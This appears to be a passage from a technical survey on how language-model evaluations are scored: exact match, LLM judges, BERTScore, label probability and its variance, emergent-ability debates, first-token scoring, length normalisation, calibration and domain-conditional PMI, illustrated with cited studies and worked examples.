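A capable judge can also fail on one kind of question. On the English version of HellaSwag, where models pick an ending for a description, seven of Bhowmik and colleagues' ten models scored between 58.3% and 90.5% by exact match, but the judge gave them only 35.2% to 42.3%. If the label is right, a reply that matches it is also right, so the judge must have rejected many correct replies. The researchers suspect that it did not accept a bare option label as equivalent to the full text of the ending. The larger DeepSeek model, which tends to repeat the ending in full, got about 93.3% from the same judge.

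### Marks that are too generous

The easiest way to close the gap is to accept more answers, but some lenient metrics accept too many. BERTScore compares two texts using the vectors a language model assigns to their words, which refines the idea behind soft-match accuracy. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its BERTScore against the label was at least 0.5. On Natural Questions, human judges scored the DPR + FiD system at 68.9%. BERTScore gave it 82.5%, which was 13.6 points too high, and exact match gave it 59.2%, which was 9.7 points too low. BERTScore also scored Bing Chat too low, at 64.8% against 79.9% from human judges, and ranked DPR + FiD first of the five systems, while the judges ranked it fourth.

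One reason is that similar words can have different meanings. Dudy and Bedrick tested whether BERTScore scores "which dog has longer hair?" as closer to "which poodle has longer hair?" than to "which cat has longer hair?" They wrote 50 such sets around rare words like "poodle" and 50 around common ones. With BERT as the underlying model, BERTScore ranked the sentences correctly in 40 of the common sets but only 14 of the rare ones.

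Partial credit has a similar flaw. Many question-answering studies report exact match alongside an F1 score, which rewards an answer for the words it shares with the label. If the label is "July 4, 1960", the wrong answer "July 4, 1961" earns 0.67 because two of its three words match, while "1960" earns only 0.5.

Searching a long answer for the label can accept a wrong answer that mentions the label only to deny it. Wang and colleagues saw this happen, but judging from their figures, it was rare. For Bing Chat on Natural Questions, string matching gave a score 14.5 points lower than human judges did and disagreed with them on 17.7% of the questions. The first figure is the share of questions where string matching rejected a correct answer minus the share where it accepted a wrong one, and the second is the sum of the two shares. String matching therefore rejected correct answers on about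 16.1% of the questions and accepted wrong ones on about 1.6%. For the other four systems, it accepted wrong answers on 0.2% to 2.3% of the questions.

Language models acting as judges make mistakes that string matching would not. When asked who was the first chief minister of West Bengal, one system answered "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy". GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, accepted this answer although the label was "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh". Wang and colleagues think GPT-3.5 may have relied on its own knowledge instead of the label.

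Exact match can also accept wrong answers when the reference label is wrong. Natural Questions lists "K'iche", a Maya people who live mostly in Guatemala, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico. Kamalloo and colleagues give the correct answer as "Mestizos", but exact match gives credit only for "K'iche".

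## Why the probability of the correct label is steadier

Even a perfect grader scores only one generated string per question. The probability of the correct label is steadier because it is calculated without generating a string. It does not depend on a random draw, and a small change in the model's probabilities can change it only by a small amount.

Take a test of 100 items with one-token answers, on which a model gives every label a probability of 0.40.

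| Scoring method | Other words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one sampled answer per item | any | 40% on average, standard deviation 4.9 points |
| Exact match, greedy decoding | one rival has 0.41 on every item | 0% |
| Exact match, greedy decoding | every rival stays below 0.40 | 100% |
| Mean label probability | any | 0.40 |

Each answer is sampled independently and matches the label with probability 0.40, so the number of matches in 100 answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.40 × 0.60), or about 4.9. Two testers with the same model could easily report 35% and 45%.

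Greedy decoding would give both testers the same result, but a small change in the model could reverse it. If further training moved 0.02 of probability from the rival to other words, the score would jump from 0% to 100%, even though the label's probability had not changed. On a real test, the gap between label and rival differs from item to item, so such a change would reverse the result on only some items.

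### Differences between items

Real items differ in difficulty, and a test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the random draw of answers. Write pᵢ for the label probability on item i and p for the average over all items. For one sampled answer per item,

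p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the variance of any score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The last term is the noise from sampling, which cannot be negative. The variance of the label probabilities across items, Var(pᵢ), is therefore at most p(1 − p), and equals it only if every label probability is 0 or 1. Scoring by label probability removes the sampling term.

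Miller works through a case where the label probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of a sampled answer's score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. Scoring by label probability removes the sampling part, which is two thirds of the variance. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5.0 points to 2.9, and a tester who samples one answer per question would need 300 questions to do as well. Averaging several sampled answers per question also reduces the variance, but by less. Two answers cut it by a third, four by half and six by five ninths.

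Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the temperature to zero (greedy decoding). In a true-or-false test with the same even spread, greedy decoding scores a question 1 if the correct label's probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the label probabilities are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the variance rises about fivefold and the average score shifts from 0.67 to 0.75.

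The probability of the correct label isn't steadier than exact match on every test. Its variance is at most p(1 − p), the variance of a 0-or-1 score with the same average p, but exact match can have a different average. If every correct label has a probability between 0.51 and 1, greedy decoding gets every question right, so exact match has no variance even though the label probabilities differ.

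When two models answer the same questions, a tester can reduce the noise further by comparing them question by question. If their label probabilities are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, which looks like a slip.)

All this applies only when the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the label depends on the reasoning it happened to write, and Miller recommends sampling several complete answers.

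### Ten copies of the same model

A model's score also depends on its random initial weights. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in those weights. They measured each model's accuracy and a continuous score, which on multiple-choice tests was the probability of the right answer, apparently divided by the total probability of all the options.

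They report a signal-to-noise ratio for both, which is the average score divided by its standard deviation across the ten models. The ratio was higher for the continuous score on every test, and often several times higher. On COPA it was 662, compared with 39.

This ratio overstates the advantage because it includes the part of the score that guessing would give. On MMLU in the lettered format, the ratio was 52 for accuracy and 348 for probability, even though the models had learned essentially nothing. Their accuracy was 25.9%, and guessing gives 25%. The distance from the guessing level divided by the standard deviation is more useful. The last two columns of the table give this figure, calculated from the published averages and ratios.

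| Test | Published ratio, accuracy | Published ratio, probability | Distance from guessing, accuracy | Distance from guessing, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| SIQA | 92 | 387 | 26 | 34 |
| PIQA | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| MMLU, cloze | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |
| MMLU, lettered | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

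By this measure, probability is better on three tests and worse on four. The probability score varies very little between the ten models, but it stays close to the guessing level. On COPA, the models chose the right answer 79% of the time but gave it 54% of the probability on average, where an even split gives 50%. Probability helps most on COPA, where accuracy is very noisy because this study uses only 100 questions.

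Comparing models that really differ gives better evidence. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how well a test separates better models from worse ones relative to random variation. Replacing the usual score with the negative log probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Small models get almost no such problems entirely right, so their usual scores are all close to zero and barely distinguish better models from worse ones.

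The advantage of label probability shrinks as models improve. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small models trained on different datasets predict which dataset would give the most accurate large model. For most small models, the probability of the correct answer predicted this at least as well as any other score. Once the small models came within a factor of ten of the full training budget, accuracy tended to predict it better, as did two continuous scores that also count the probability on wrong answers. This makes sense because accuracy depends on whether a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, and label probability leaves out the wrong answers.

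Qian and colleagues found the same trend. Label probability won 93% of its comparisons with other scores on models with 2 billion parameters but only 63% on three larger ones, while accuracy's win rate rose from 6% to 37%. On the larger models, accuracy also increased more consistently during training, winning 53% of the comparisons on that criterion against 44% for label probability.

### Small changes inside a model

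Researchers who study the inner workings of a model often make a small change to it and look for a small effect on its output. Exact match misses most such effects because the top answer stays the same. Opiełka and colleagues therefore measured the change in label probability:

ΔP = P_after(y) − P_before(y)

where y is the label, and "before" and "after" refer to the change in the model.

Their experiments used function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text), recorded while the model solves a task such as giving opposites. They added this vector to the model's internal state at the last token of a new prompt, which contained three pairs of opposites, two pairs of English words with their French translations, and then a new English word, such as "salty".

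Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B continued "salty" with "sa", the start of the French "salé", with probability 0.49, and with "sweet" with probability 0.02. The function vector for opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, "fresh" by 16 and "bland" by 6. A second kind of vector, built from heads that respond to a task in the same way across prompt formats, raised "sweet" by 49 points. Exact match would give both vectors the same score here, since either one makes "sweet" the most probable answer.

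The difference was much larger when the researchers took the vectors from multiple-choice prompts. The function vector then raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, and "sweet" was not among the five tokens whose probability rose most. The second kind of vector still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

Opiełka and colleagues also used label probability to find which heads matter for a task. They gave the model scrambled examples, such as "house" → "cold" and "eagle" → "small", so it could not work out the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and recorded how much the label's probability rose. The effect was close to zero for most heads and clear for only a few. Because a single head rarely changes the top answer, exact match would score many of the useful heads at zero too.

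Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, look for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. To estimate how much each internal connection matters, they calculate the slope of the score, meaning how fast it changes when the connection's input changes slightly. They need a continuous score because exact match stays at 0 or 1 under almost any slight change, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and they would find nothing.

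Some scores compare the total probability of right answers with that of wrong ones. After "The keys on the cabinet", the score is the total probability of verbs that fit a plural subject minus that of verbs that don't. After "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", it is the total probability of 43 to 99 minus that of all numbers up to 42. These sums include every right token, whereas the probability of a single label falls as the number of its synonyms grows.

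For tasks with one right and one wrong word, such as "she" and "he", Hanna and colleagues usually subtract one logit from the other. The softmax divides both words' exponentiated logits by the same total, so this difference equals the logarithm of P(she)/P(he). Other words can therefore gain or lose probability without changing the difference, as long as the logits of "she" and "he" stay the same.

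A graded score also shows how complete a circuit is. Hanna and colleagues run the circuit on the original prompt while the rest of the model behaves as if the prompt had been altered, for example from "keys" to "key". Suppose the full model scores 0.80 on the original prompt and −0.80 on the altered one. A circuit that scores 0.56 has recovered 1.36 points of the 1.60-point gap, or 85%, the minimum they accept.

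### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scores

Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

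Their argument starts from the fact that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows. They assume that the probability of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row, and each is right independently of the others, the chance of getting all of them right is p^L. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

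The table shows a five-token answer. The third column approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer.

| Probability of each token | Chance of an exact match | Tokens to correct | Log probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 | −3.47 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 | −1.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

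Between the first and third rows, the number of tokens to correct falls steadily, while the chance of an exact match stays low and then rises sharply. On a small test, a 3% success rate may be measured as zero, which makes the later rise look even more abrupt.

For long answers, the probability of the label still follows the same steep curve as the second column. But it avoids the separate jump that occurs when the label becomes more probable than its strongest competitor. For an answer with several tokens, log probability changes more smoothly because it is a sum over the tokens.

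Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by edit distance. With more test questions, even the small models were above chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the jumps others had marked there occurred under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use these scores. A more direct check used LaMDA, a family of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right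 option, 0 for the others), and a lower score is better.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Critics have questioned the existing emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench. The score divides the total change in performance by the typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. This is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although the last step is plainly a jump.

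Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps with continuous scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared each model's results on 12 tests with its pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of its training text. On eight tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

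Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both measures began to improve at about the same threshold, but performance then climbed gradually. The result therefore better supports the claim that nobody could have predicted the improvement from weaker models than the claim that it was sudden.

The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but this isn't necessarily evidence of smooth progress, because the score can improve without the model learning any answers. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a quarter of the questions right by luck, and its average Brier score is 1.5. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 doesn't know any answers either, but its Brier score is 0.75, half the error of the first.

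Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters and tested it on MMLU throughout training. In the lettered format, both its accuracy and the probability it gave the correct answer jumped after about 800 billion tokens. The smaller models in the study were already well above chance in the cloze format while still at chance in the lettered one. The jump may therefore have come from learning to match answers to letters rather than from suddenly acquiring the knowledge.

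In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise between the two camps. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size that differed only in their random starting state fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model per size would see a sudden jump wherever the first success happened to occur.

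To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer, and the two groups remained. The team also took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some of the 80 models scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others reached 25% or more. The log probability of the answers also fell into two groups, and a statistical test found that this was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

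All-or-nothing scores created some of the reported jumps, as the arithmetic results show, but they cannot explain the jumps that also appear in probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also uses continuous measures, as others had called for, and still finds discontinuous changes in small models.

### Probabilities and prompted answers

A tester can also ask a model what it knows. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this method with measuring probabilities directly. For example, to test whether a model knows that a plural subject takes a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the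 model to report on its own predictions.

Hu and Levy tested six models, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied"

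Each task had a direct version and three prompted ones. The direct version gave the best results in almost every case. The exceptions included the two davinci models, which did relatively well with one of the prompts on the second task. The further a prompt was from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

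Hu and Levy's experiment compared different tasks, though, not noisy and steady scores. They scored the prompted versions by probability too, for instance by comparing "Yes" with "No", so neither version involved random draws. They also gave the models no solved examples, which might have helped with the prompted questions.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested three newer models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters and each in a base and an instruction-trained version. The models had to tell plausible sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" from less plausible ones such as "The boy tutored the nanny". The log probability of the sentence worked well for all six versions. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any prompt. The results for Mistral on nanny-type sentences varied widely:

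| Method | Base Mistral | Instruction-trained Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of each sentence | 82% | 73% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 63% | 84% |
| Rating each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| "Is this sentence plausible?" | 14% | 46% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two rows and 25% on the last. A prompt gave the best result in the table, so log probabilities are not always more accurate. But a tester would have to know in advance which prompt suits which model, while using the log probability required no such choice. Instruction training also lowered the accuracy of the probabilities here, from 82% to 73%.

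In a more recent study, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models of up to 12 billion parameters. They wrote 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. In each pair, one sentence follows the standard rules and the other breaks them. They compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, and also asked the model which one was correct, presenting every pair in both orders.

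Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than 5% of pairs, because they nearly always gave the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for. The model with the third-highest prompted accuracy chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than one pair in five. Instruction training mattered more than size: a 12-billion-parameter model without it failed this check, while a 4-billion-parameter model with it passed on about two-thirds of pairs. For models that fail the check, the prompted score mainly measures how much they favour one letter.

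### Steady scores that measure the wrong thing

A score can have no noise and still be useless. A program that reports 0.40 for every model would be perfectly steady.

The Ukrainian test has a less trivial example. Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone, so a speaker calling Oleh should say "Olezhe". The models gave the correct sentence the higher probability 95.1% of the time on subject-verb agreement but only 15.3% of the time on forms of address, and the figure for the 16 models without special training in Ukrainian was 7.9%. Repeating the measurement would give the same figures. Part of the problem is that the correct forms have more tokens on average, but dividing by the number of tokens raised the score only to 32.3%.

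The low score reflects a real tendency of the models to write "Oleh" where the rules require "Olezhe". One model with further training on Ukrainian text got 95.0% right with the length correction. But a model that gives a form a low probability may still recognize it as correct. When asked directly, the models were right 32.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing but about twice their accuracy when scored by raw probabilities.

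Qian and colleagues warn that a test can meet their criteria for a good score, such as steady improvement during training, without measuring what matters. They ranked six Norwegian models with two reasonable set-ups, one using accuracy and the cloze format and the other using label probability and the lettered format. The rankings were largely reversed, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6. The set-ups differed in several other ways too, so label probability is not solely responsible, but a developer cannot tell from its steadiness which ranking to believe.

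### Averages and proper scoring rules

Testers can average label probabilities or their logarithms, and the two averages have different weaknesses. An average of logarithms can depend on very few items. Suppose a model gives 99 labels a probability of 0.5 each and one label a probability of 10⁻²⁰, perhaps because the label contains a typo. That one item lowers the mean probability only from 0.50 to 0.495, but it lowers the mean log probability from −0.69 to −1.15, which is equivalent to lowering the geometric mean of the probabilities from 0.50 to 0.32.

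The plain average of the label probability, by contrast, can reward overconfidence. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score and the log probability are strictly proper, but the average label probability is not even proper.

Suppose the next word is "sick" in 60% of cases and "tired" in 40%, and the model can divide its probability between these two words in any proportion. The table shows the expected scores for three splits.

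| Probability on "sick" | Exact match, greedy | Mean label probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Exact match gives all three models the same score. The Brier score and the log probability are best for the accurate model, in the first row. The mean label probability is best for the model that is certain of "sick" and wrong 40% of the time.

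Lowering the temperature can produce this effect without any training. Going from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "sick" from 0.60 to 0.69 and the mean label probability from 0.52 to 0.54, but the Brier score would get slightly worse, from 0.48 to 0.50. On questions where the label is not the model's top answer, the same change would usually lower the label probability. If someone samples answers at the lower temperature, 0.54 is still the right estimate of how often those answers will match the label.

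## What the probability of one string still gets wrong

Label probability does not depend on a lucky draw, but synonyms lower it just as they lower an exact-match score. It is the product of two factors:

P(y | x) = P(𝒢 | x) × s

Here P(𝒢 | x) is the class probability and s is the label's share of its class, which is how often the model uses this wording when it expresses that meaning. The share of "sick" is 0.24 / 0.62 = 0.39 in cases A and B, and 0.24 / 0.26 = 0.92 in case C.

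The label's share of the probability is small when the label is a rare wording, like "whirlpool bath", or has many synonyms. Long labels also tend to have low probabilities. So a label probability of 0.60 on one item and 0.24 on another doesn't show that the model knows the first answer better. A model could also score higher on a task about capital cities than on one with answers like "sick" just because capitals have fewer other names.

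Changes in label probability have the same problem. Suppose an intervention doubles the class probability from 0.30 to 0.60 on two tasks. If the label's share of the class probability is 0.39, the label probability rises by 12 points, and if the share is 0.92, it rises by 28. The label probability doubles in both cases because the share cancels in the ratio, so changes in log probability are easier to compare across tasks than plain differences. This only works if the intervention doesn't change the share. An intervention that also made the model's wording more formal could move probability from "sick" to "unwell" and lower the label probability while the class probability went up.

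### Scoring only the first token

Some researchers score only the first token of each answer. This takes a single forward pass for any number of answers and avoids comparing strings of different lengths. But the first token's probability also includes the probability of every other string that starts with that token, and this extra probability can be large.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested how well a linear formula applied to a model's internal state reproduces the model's own next token for facts such as a person's father or a country's capital. In one extreme case, where the fact was a person's university, the model's most probable next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A formula that always gave "University" would match the model 59% of the time without distinguishing the University of Chicago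 from the University of Oxford.

Different numeric answers can also share a first token. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses the probability of the final answer's first token to track how settled a model is on that answer as it reasons. On one competition problem, the final answer was 49, but 420 and 406, two wrong answers the model might have given at an earlier point, also begin with the token "4". A high probability for "4" at that point is therefore weak evidence that the model had settled on 49.

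*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) deals with this by scoring the end of the answer as well, as the number-picking study did. The interface returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, so the researchers also flagged every case where the valid answers' combined probability was below 0.90.

A label can share its first token with words that aren't answers. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the tokenizer splits "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES" into "REF" and "UTES". Far more words begin with "S" than with "REF". The researchers score whole words, and note that in rare cases the most probable first token belonged to a different label from the most probable full word.

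Spaces cause a less visible error. Some tokenizers put a separate marker at the start of a word. If a program tokenizes the options "10", "30" and "50" on their own, they may all begin with that marker and so get the same first-token score. Guo and colleagues saw this on two of seven models. Tokenizing each option as a continuation of the prompt removes the error in most cases, but on one model, Phi-3, the options still shared a first token unless the prompt ended in a space.

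Guo and colleagues also tried a prompt from G-Eval, a method for rating texts, which ends in "Coherence:" with no space after it. Adding a space before each of the five ratings raised their total first-token probability on a Qwen3 model from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But on all seven models, the five ratings now began with the same space token, so every text got the same score. Checking only the total probability would not have revealed this problem.

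A rule looser than exact match can hide mistakes. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, used six short tasks, including opposites, capitals, plurals and past tenses. They counted an answer as correct if the most probable next token began with the first three letters of the expected answer, ignoring case, and they say that this is not exact match. Under this rule "cat" passes when the label is "cats", and "walk" passes when it is "walked", so a model that only repeated the word in the prompt would get credit for many plurals and past tenses.

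A right first token does not guarantee a right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) edited the internal states of models on questions they had got wrong. The edit produced the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of these failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied wrong answers from models that seemed to know the right one. In about 80% of them, the first token fitted some form of the right answer but the rest did not. The answers in these studies were harder than the opposite of "happy", and the error mostly disappears for labels that are a single token.

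### Adding up listed variants

The direct way to correct for surface form competition is to list variants of each answer and add up their probabilities to estimate the class probability. Scoring six variants of each of four options takes 24 scores instead of 4, which adds little compute. Making the list takes more effort, because a person or another model has to write it.

Some testers keep only the best variant. *RAMP* (2026), which tests models on yes-or-no questions, does this with the one-token spellings of "yes" and "no", mainly to have a fixed rule that works across tokenizers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* argues for using the best wording because the test should measure whether the model knows the fact in any form, while an average or a sum would measure whether it accepts every form. That objection applies to an average but not to a sum, which can reach 0.60 with a single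 variant at 0.60.

Adding up probabilities over paraphrases can also make classification much worse. *GEN-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) sorted texts into categories by scoring a sentence for each label, such as "This is terrible." for a negative review and "This is amazing." for a positive one. ChatGPT wrote 20 paraphrases of each sentence, the researchers checked them, and each run used up to ten. With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, adding up over the paraphrases scored lower than using one sentence on 12 of 17 datasets. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the score fell from 65.9 to 43.6 (out of 100), while on a set of Yelp reviews it rose from 64.2 to 76.7.

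A likely reason is that the probabilities of whole sentences differ by factors of thousands. The sum is then close to the probability of the most common sentence on the list, so the label with that sentence is chosen regardless of the review. The same table supports this explanation, because summing the probabilities helped on 13 of the 17 datasets when Kumar and colleagues first divided each sentence's probability by its probability without the text.

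### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Instead of listing variants by hand, a tester can sample n complete answers from the model, group those that mean the same, and count the k answers in the label's group. The fraction k/n estimates the class probability. This method finds variants that nobody would have listed, still works when one string is the beginning of another, and can be used on commercial models that don't reveal probabilities.

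Estimating the probability of a meaning by sampling answers and grouping them is noisy. For a class probability of 0.62, ten samples give a standard error of 0.15, and a hundred give 0.05. If the right meaning has a probability of only 0.01, ten samples will miss it nine times out of ten. Measuring a change of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 could take 5,000 sampled answers before the change and 5,000 after it, spread over the test. Grouping also adds errors, because another model usually decides which answers mean the same thing. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the approximation inherently noisy, and point out that the method they cite used it to estimate uncertainty, not to raise accuracy.

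It seems better to combine the two methods. Twenty samples in case A would almost certainly include "ill" and would include "unwell" 88% of the time. The tester can then look up the exact probability of each string found and add them, so sampling noise affects only which strings are counted.

### Dividing by length

Length normalisation replaces the log probability of an answer by its average per token:

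score(y) = (1/k) × log P(y | x)

where k is the number of tokens. Many testers divide by the number of characters instead. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, explains why: the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, so two models could divide the same answer by different numbers. It adds that the choice makes little difference when the answers are long or similar in length.

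The division takes almost no computation, but it favors strings whose later tokens are easy to guess. Suppose case A also had the option "on top of the world", with invented token probabilities of 0.01, 0.40, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The whole string has a probability of about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of the 0.30 for "tired". But its geometric mean per token is 0.31, so it beats "tired" even though the man stayed in bed.

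*Under the Influence* (2026) ran into errors with both plain log probability and log probability divided by length when comparing pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Plain log probability favours the shorter sentence. In the paper's tokenizer, "himself" is two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns are one, so plain scoring passed too many of those pairs. With words like "ever", which need a word such as "only" earlier in the sentence, the grammatical sentence was the longer one, and dividing by length let a control model pass the test spuriously.

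There is also no single best unit of length to divide an answer's log-probability by. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, dividing by characters often did better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, but models trained to write out the answer's label often did better with tokens.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest why a correction as crude as dividing by length works at all. Tokenizers tend to build vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a string roughly measures how rare the string is. Dividing by length would then indirectly correct for rarity.

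### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, corrects for a model's preference among a fixed set of labels. The tester gives the model inputs with no content, records the probability of each label, and finds weights w and constants b that make all the labels equally likely on those inputs. For a real input x, the tester then chooses the label y with the largest value of w × P(y | x) + b.

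The simplest such weighting divides each label's probability by its probability on an empty input. Suppose a model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.06 and "negative" 0.02 on an empty review, and 0.09 and 0.05 on a real one. Plain scoring predicts "positive" for the real review. Division gives "positive" a score of 1.5 and "negative" 2.5, so the prediction becomes "negative".

Calibration needs the same labels on every item, as in sorting reviews or news stories. It also assumes that a model with no evidence should give all labels equal probability, which may not suit a dataset where one label is much more common. Holtzman and colleagues compared published calibration results on five datasets with their own method, using two sizes of GPT-3. Calibration did better in one of the ten comparisons, scoring 75.8% against 71.4% on film reviews with the 175-billion-parameter model.

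### Domain-conditional PMI

Holtzman and colleagues' own method extends the division to answers that change from item to item. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more likely one thing becomes once another is known. The score is

P(y | x) / P(y | d)

where d is a short generic lead-in that contains the kind of question but not its content. For COPA the lead-in was "because", and for CommonsenseQA it was "? the answer is:". They tried dividing by the probability of y with no lead-in at all, but those values varied wildly, since models rarely have to predict a fragment from nothing.

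In case A, suppose the lead-in is "because he felt", followed by "sick" with probability 0.04 and "tired" with probability 0.10. These numbers are invented.

| | After the full prompt | After the lead-in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| sick | 0.24 | 0.04 | 6.0 |

The full prompt makes "tired" three times as probable and "sick" six times as probable, so the method chooses "sick". It does not score "ill" or "unwell".

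It can do without them because of the label's share. If "sick" has the same share s of its class after the lead-in as after the full prompt, then

P(y | x) / P(y | d) = s × P(𝒢 | x) / (s × P(𝒢 | d)) = P(𝒢 | x) / P(𝒢 | d)

and competition drops out. With a share of 0.39, the class of "sick" has a probability of about 0.10 after the lead-in, the same as "tired", so here the ratios put the two meanings in the order of their class probabilities, 0.62 and 0.30.

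When one meaning is more common than the other, the division also favours the rarer one, as the discussion of COPA Flipped noted. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), which ranks possible diagnoses from patients' own accounts, uses a version with an adjustable strength α:

score = log P(y | x) − α × log P(y | d)

with both logarithms averaged over the tokens. At α = 0 the generic probability has no effect, and the paper warns that above 1 the score can penalise diagnoses that are common and correct. It settles on 1. In case A, any strength above about 0.24 is enough to put "sick" ahead of "tired".

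### Scoring the question given the answer

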